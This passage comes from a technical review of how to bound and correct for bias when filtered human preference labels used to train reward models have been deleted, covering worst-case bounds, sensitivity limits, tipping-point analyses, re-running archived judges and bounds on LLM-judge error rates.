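| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Standard weighting and doubly robust methods did little better than the naive method, and sometimes worse, because the researchers had to count silence as dislike to apply them. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method fell from about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users acted to about 0.10 when 90% did.

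The researchers then used the reward models to train language models to refuse harmful requests. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.838 with the naive reward model and 0.906 with the best alternative. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the responses.

The simulation assumed that only satisfied users copy an answer. Real users also copy answers to complain about them or by mistake, and the researchers name misclicks as a problem for future work. A developer could check the assumption by asking a random sample of users, including those who did nothing, whether they liked the answer.

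## What can still be learned after the rejected data is deleted

A developer who deleted the rejected labels without saving an audit sample can no longer tell from the data which answer is right. The developer can still work out which answers are possible and narrow the range with assumptions or new feedback.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose only the number of rejected records survives. In the example of brief and long answers, the developer has 3,000 "brief" labels, 4,500 "long" labels and a log entry showing 2,500 rejections. If all the rejected labels were "long", true support for brevity was 3,000 out of 10,000, or 30%. If they were all "brief", it was 5,500 out of 10,000, or 55%. The corresponding reward gap ranges from −0.85 to 0.20, so the developer can't tell which kind of answer most people preferred.

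*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reviews the history of these bounds, which Manski proposed in 1989. Their width equals the share of missing labels, here 25 percentage points. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious calculation for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should report wide ranges when the data support nothing narrower. He objects to the habit of assuming that data are missing at random to get a single number, which here would be 40%.

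The range of 30% to 55% still holds if some of the rejected records deserved removal, because excluding any of them from the total gives a share within the same limits. The range doesn't account for careless labels among the kept records.

Counts for each type of record make the bounds more useful. In the example of recipes and health questions, the filter kept 40% of the recipe comparisons and 90% of the health ones. Support for brevity could be from 28% to 88% on recipes, but only from 27% to 37% on health, so the developer can be sure that most people preferred long answers to health questions.

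The range also narrows if some records are missing for reasons unrelated to the label. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved. If a storage fault had destroyed 1,000 of the 2,500 missing records at random, the other 9,000 original records would still be representative, and the range would shrink to 33–50%.

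If the number of rejects is lost too, the kept data gives no useful bound, but a rough figure from another source can restore one. If the developer had published that filtering removed at most 40% of the data, support for brevity would lie between 24% and 64%. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, use outside facts such as survey response rates and population averages in this way. With relatively few such facts, they obtained informative ranges for the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a health study with very unrepresentative volunteers.

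### Limiting how far the filter can lean

The worst case requires a filter that deleted labels of only one kind. A developer who considers that implausible can assume that neither label's keep probability is more than Γ times the other's. Among the kept labels, the odds in favour of brevity are 3,000 to 4,500, or 2/3. The filter multiplied the true odds by the ratio of the two keep probabilities, so the true odds lie between (2/3)/Γ and (2/3) × Γ.

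| Γ | Support for brevity, number of rejects lost | Support for brevity, 2,500 rejects known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 34.8–45.5% | 34.8–45.5% |
| 1.5 | 30.8–50% | 30.8–50% |
| 2 | 25–57.1% | 30–55% |
| 5 | 11.8–76.9% | 30–55% |

The assumption helps most when the number of rejects is lost, because it is then the only limit. If the number is known, setting Γ above about 1.8 does not tighten the worst-case bounds.

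In *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities*, Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) apply this kind of limit, which they credit to Aronow and Lee, to mathematics scores from Chile. The 847 students in their data belonged to the Aymara minority and had chosen to take a national test, on which they averaged 502. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take the test, the average for all Aymara students could lie anywhere from 410 to 591. Assuming that scores were spread symmetrically around the average narrowed this range to 426 to 578. Preferences between two responses have no comparable shape that could be used to narrow the range.

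Some studies limit the odds of selection instead of the probability, and the two limits are not interchangeable. The filter in the example keeps 90% of "long" labels and 60% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) compares the odds of keeping a record with a given label to the odds for all records with the same features. Those odds are 9 to 1 for "long" labels and 3 to 1 overall, so the same filter needs a limit of 3 on the odds scale.

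A developer may find it easier to directly assume a limit on the difference between kept and rejected records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for predictive algorithms. If support for brevity among the rejected labels were within 20 points of the 40% among the kept labels, overall support would be between 35% and 45%. In the example, this assumption is false because 80% of the rejected labels favoured brevity, so the range misses the true value of 50%.

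### How strong a bias would reverse a conclusion

The right value of Γ may be unknown, but the developer can report the value at which a conclusion would change. If the kept labels favor long answers by 60% to 40%, for example, a filter with Γ = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 could have produced that majority from an even split. The conclusion that most people prefer long answers is therefore secure only if Γ is below 1.5. With a 90% to 10% split, it would hold for any Γ below 9.

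Medical statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* recommends it for researchers who find it hard to choose a value in advance. A finding usually loses statistical significance before the estimate reverses, and *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis with causes of failure* (2025) reports the range of assumptions over which a finding stays significant. The majority for long answers stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.43 with 7,500 kept labels, and would stop at about 1.30 with 750 labels in the same proportions.

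A tipping point means little until compared with the biases likely in practice. In a simulated example, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* found that a treatment's apparent benefit would vanish if the missing patients were 7.2 points worse off than predicted. Patients who answered the questionnaire differed from those who didn't by 4–6 points on recorded characteristics, so a hidden difference of 7.2 points was just about plausible.

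Earlier examples can serve as similar benchmarks for filters. The judge that favoured its own model family kept 76.7% of one label and 63.3% of the other, a ratio of 1.21, which could not reverse a 60–40 majority. But an agreement filter whose judge ignored people's choices and picked the long answer 60% of the time would have a ratio of 1.5, enough to turn an even split into a 60–40 majority. With a strict agreement filter, Γ makes sense only as an average over many similar pairs.

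### Running the old filter on new feedback

If the judge and the filter's rule still exist, the developer can measure the keep probabilities instead of assuming them. Suppose the developer collects 2,000 new comparisons, 1,000 with each label, and runs the archived judge on them without deleting anything. The filter would keep 600 of the "brief" labels and 900 of the "long" ones. Dividing the counts of surviving old labels by these rates gives an estimated 5,000 labels of each kind before filtering, or 50% support for brevity. Sampling error in the keep rates makes this estimate uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points.

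The old and new users don't need to have the same preferences. If 60% of the new labels were "brief", the filter would keep 720 of 1,200 "brief" labels and 720 of 800 "long" ones. The keep rates would still be 0.6 and 0.9, so the estimate for the old data would still be 50%.

The method assumes that the filter treats old and new records of the same type alike when they have the same label. Suppose that half the old pairs had answers of similar length, and the filter kept 80% of both labels. In the other half, the lengths were very different, and the filter kept 40% of the "brief" labels and all the "long" ones. If 80% of the new pairs have answers of similar length, the overall keep rates will be 72% for "brief" and 84% for "long", and the corrected share of "brief" labels will be 43.8% instead of the true 50%. Measuring the rates separately for each type of pair and applying them to the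 old pairs of that type would recover the 50%.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with judges that decide whether AI agents have completed a task. It cites an analysis in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest attempts but only 18–48% among the longest. In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Reviewing a random sample of each agent's attempts kept the average error below 0.3 points.

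Estimating a separate rate for each type of attempt requires many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 types and required at least five labels of each outcome, 600 labels covered only 21% of the attempts they wanted to correct, and 4,800 covered 80%. A developer may have to use only a few broad types, defined by the features most likely to influence the judge, such as the difference in length.

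Several checks can expose a bad match between old and new feedback:

- Run the archived judge on the old kept records. They should all pass again. If many fail, the judge, its instructions or the threshold must have changed.
- Compare the predicted size of the old dataset with the log. The wrong rates above, 0.72 and 0.84, imply about 9,520 original records, when the log shows 10,000. This check can miss errors that cancel out. Keep rates of 0.75 for both labels would also imply 10,000.
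- Compare the old kept records with the new ones that pass, by topic, length and judge score.
- Measure the keep rates in two separate batches of new feedback. If they differ within the same type of pair, the types are too broad or something unrecorded affects the filter.

A judge that memorised the old labels in training will have kept more of them than it would keep of new ones. If the filter deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of each batch, the developer has to apply the old cutoff score to the new batch rather than remove its lowest 20%. Nobody appears to have tested this method on deleted preference data.

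### Comparing the kept data with outside data

A representative survey or an unfiltered public dataset can also help. If a survey on the same kinds of pairs found 45–50% support for brevity, the developer could conclude that the filter had kept "brief" labels at 67–81% of the rate for "long" ones. But this assumes that the filter caused the whole gap between the survey and the kept data, when other differences between them could explain it.

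One factor is which responses people were shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which were selected to express different values. Their preferences varied widely, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses matched only 41% of those preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled from a model in the usual way contained at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

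A developer might therefore find less support for traditional answers in the kept data than in the survey and blame the filter, when the actual reason is that annotators rarely saw such answers. An annotator pool that leans the opposite way from the filter can also hide the filter's bias. The same team has released Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons built from more varied responses. It would be a poor match for a dataset of ordinary model outputs unless the developer compared only similar prompts and responses. Public datasets may also have been filtered themselves, as HelpSteer2 was.

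The developer can remove the difference in responses by asking new people about the old kept pairs. If people are evenly split on every pair, the new labels will be 50% "brief" where the kept labels are 40%, and the bias will be obvious. But if everyone agrees about each pair and the preferred style varies only from pair to pair, the new labels will repeat the old 40%, because the missing "brief" labels belong to pairs the filter removed. A match between old and new labels is therefore weak evidence that the filter was neutral.

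### Using another model's verdicts on the rejects

The developer can learn more if they deleted only the labels and still have the text of the rejected pairs. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* uses a language model's assessment of every record. These assessments can be inaccurate, as long as they are unrelated to whether the label is missing among records with the same true label and recorded features.

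Suppose a second model picks the brief answer for 70% of the kept records labeled "brief" and 20% of those labeled "long". It also picks the brief answer for 60% of the 2,500 rejected pairs. If the 70% and 20% rates also hold for the rejected pairs, the share *p* of rejected labels that were "brief" satisfies 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.6, so *p* is 80%, which matches the true share. With more than two possible ratings, this method may give only a range. In partly simulated tests on customer-service conversations, the ranges were about 89% narrower than worst-case bounds.

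The assumption is hard to defend for an agreement filter. The filter's own judge violates it because its verdict decides which labels go missing, and other models make many of the same mistakes. The first judge picked the long answer wherever a "brief" label was rejected, and the second model would tend to pick the long answer there too. If the second model picked the brief answer for only 50% of the rejected "brief" labels and 40% of the rejected "long" ones, the same calculation would give *p* = 56% and overall support of 44%, less than halfway from 40% to the truth. The paper includes a setting that widens the range to allow for such violations, but the developer has to choose how large the violations might be.

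### Choosing between models without the missing labels

A developer may be able to pick the better of two reward models without knowing the deleted labels. Liu and colleagues study algorithms whose outcomes are only partly observed. They fill in every missing label with the existing algorithm's own decision, which is the assumption most favourable to it. If an alternative is more accurate even under this assumption, it is more accurate whatever the missing labels were.

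For example, suppose a new reward model correctly predicts 600 more of the 7,500 kept labels than the current one, and the two models disagree on 500 of the rejected pairs. Even if the current model were right about all 500, the new one would still be ahead by 100. If they disagreed on 700 rejected pairs, the comparison would be inconclusive. Liu and colleagues prove a stronger result, giving conditions under which one alternative improves accuracy for both of two groups of people without being less fair. They place no limits on how selection works, but have not yet applied the method to real data.

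### Judges whose error rates are only bounded

Researchers who evaluate language models with imperfect judges have developed similar methods. The sensitivity and specificity correction requires exact error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it assuming that people agree or that a rule settles their disagreements. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses estimated error rates to adjust a pass mark. If a model may fail at most 5% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 10% of good answers, the judge should flag no more than 14% of the model's answers (0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05).

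Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what remains when people have established only minimum accuracy levels. Without such minimums, they prove, the judges' verdicts are consistent with any true share from 0% to 100%, however many models vote, because the models may all make the same mistakes. If sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity at least *b*, and the judge gives a positive verdict in a share *p* of cases, then

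(*p* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ true share ≤ *p* / *a*

In the example, the judge picked the brief answer in 35% of all pairs. With minimums of 0.6 and 0.9, true support for brevity lies between 28% and 58%. The worst-case bounds from the kept labels are slightly tighter, but this range could be computed even if no human labels had been kept. In a test on toxicity labels from three models, recording each model's verdict instead of only the vote count roughly halved the width of the range.

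Ameur and colleagues use bounds for types of case where nobody has measured the judge's accuracy. In one example, these made up 20% of cases, so the true success rate could lie between 44.5% and 64.5%. The actual rate was 52.5%. Assuming the judge was as accurate on long attempts as on short ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use bounds to make a single estimate more precise. They estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to intervals calculated from a small set of human labels. On toxicity and safety data, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The intervals are narrow,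 and each has only a 75% probability of containing the true rate. An interval that misses the true rate can cause a bias that more data won't remove.
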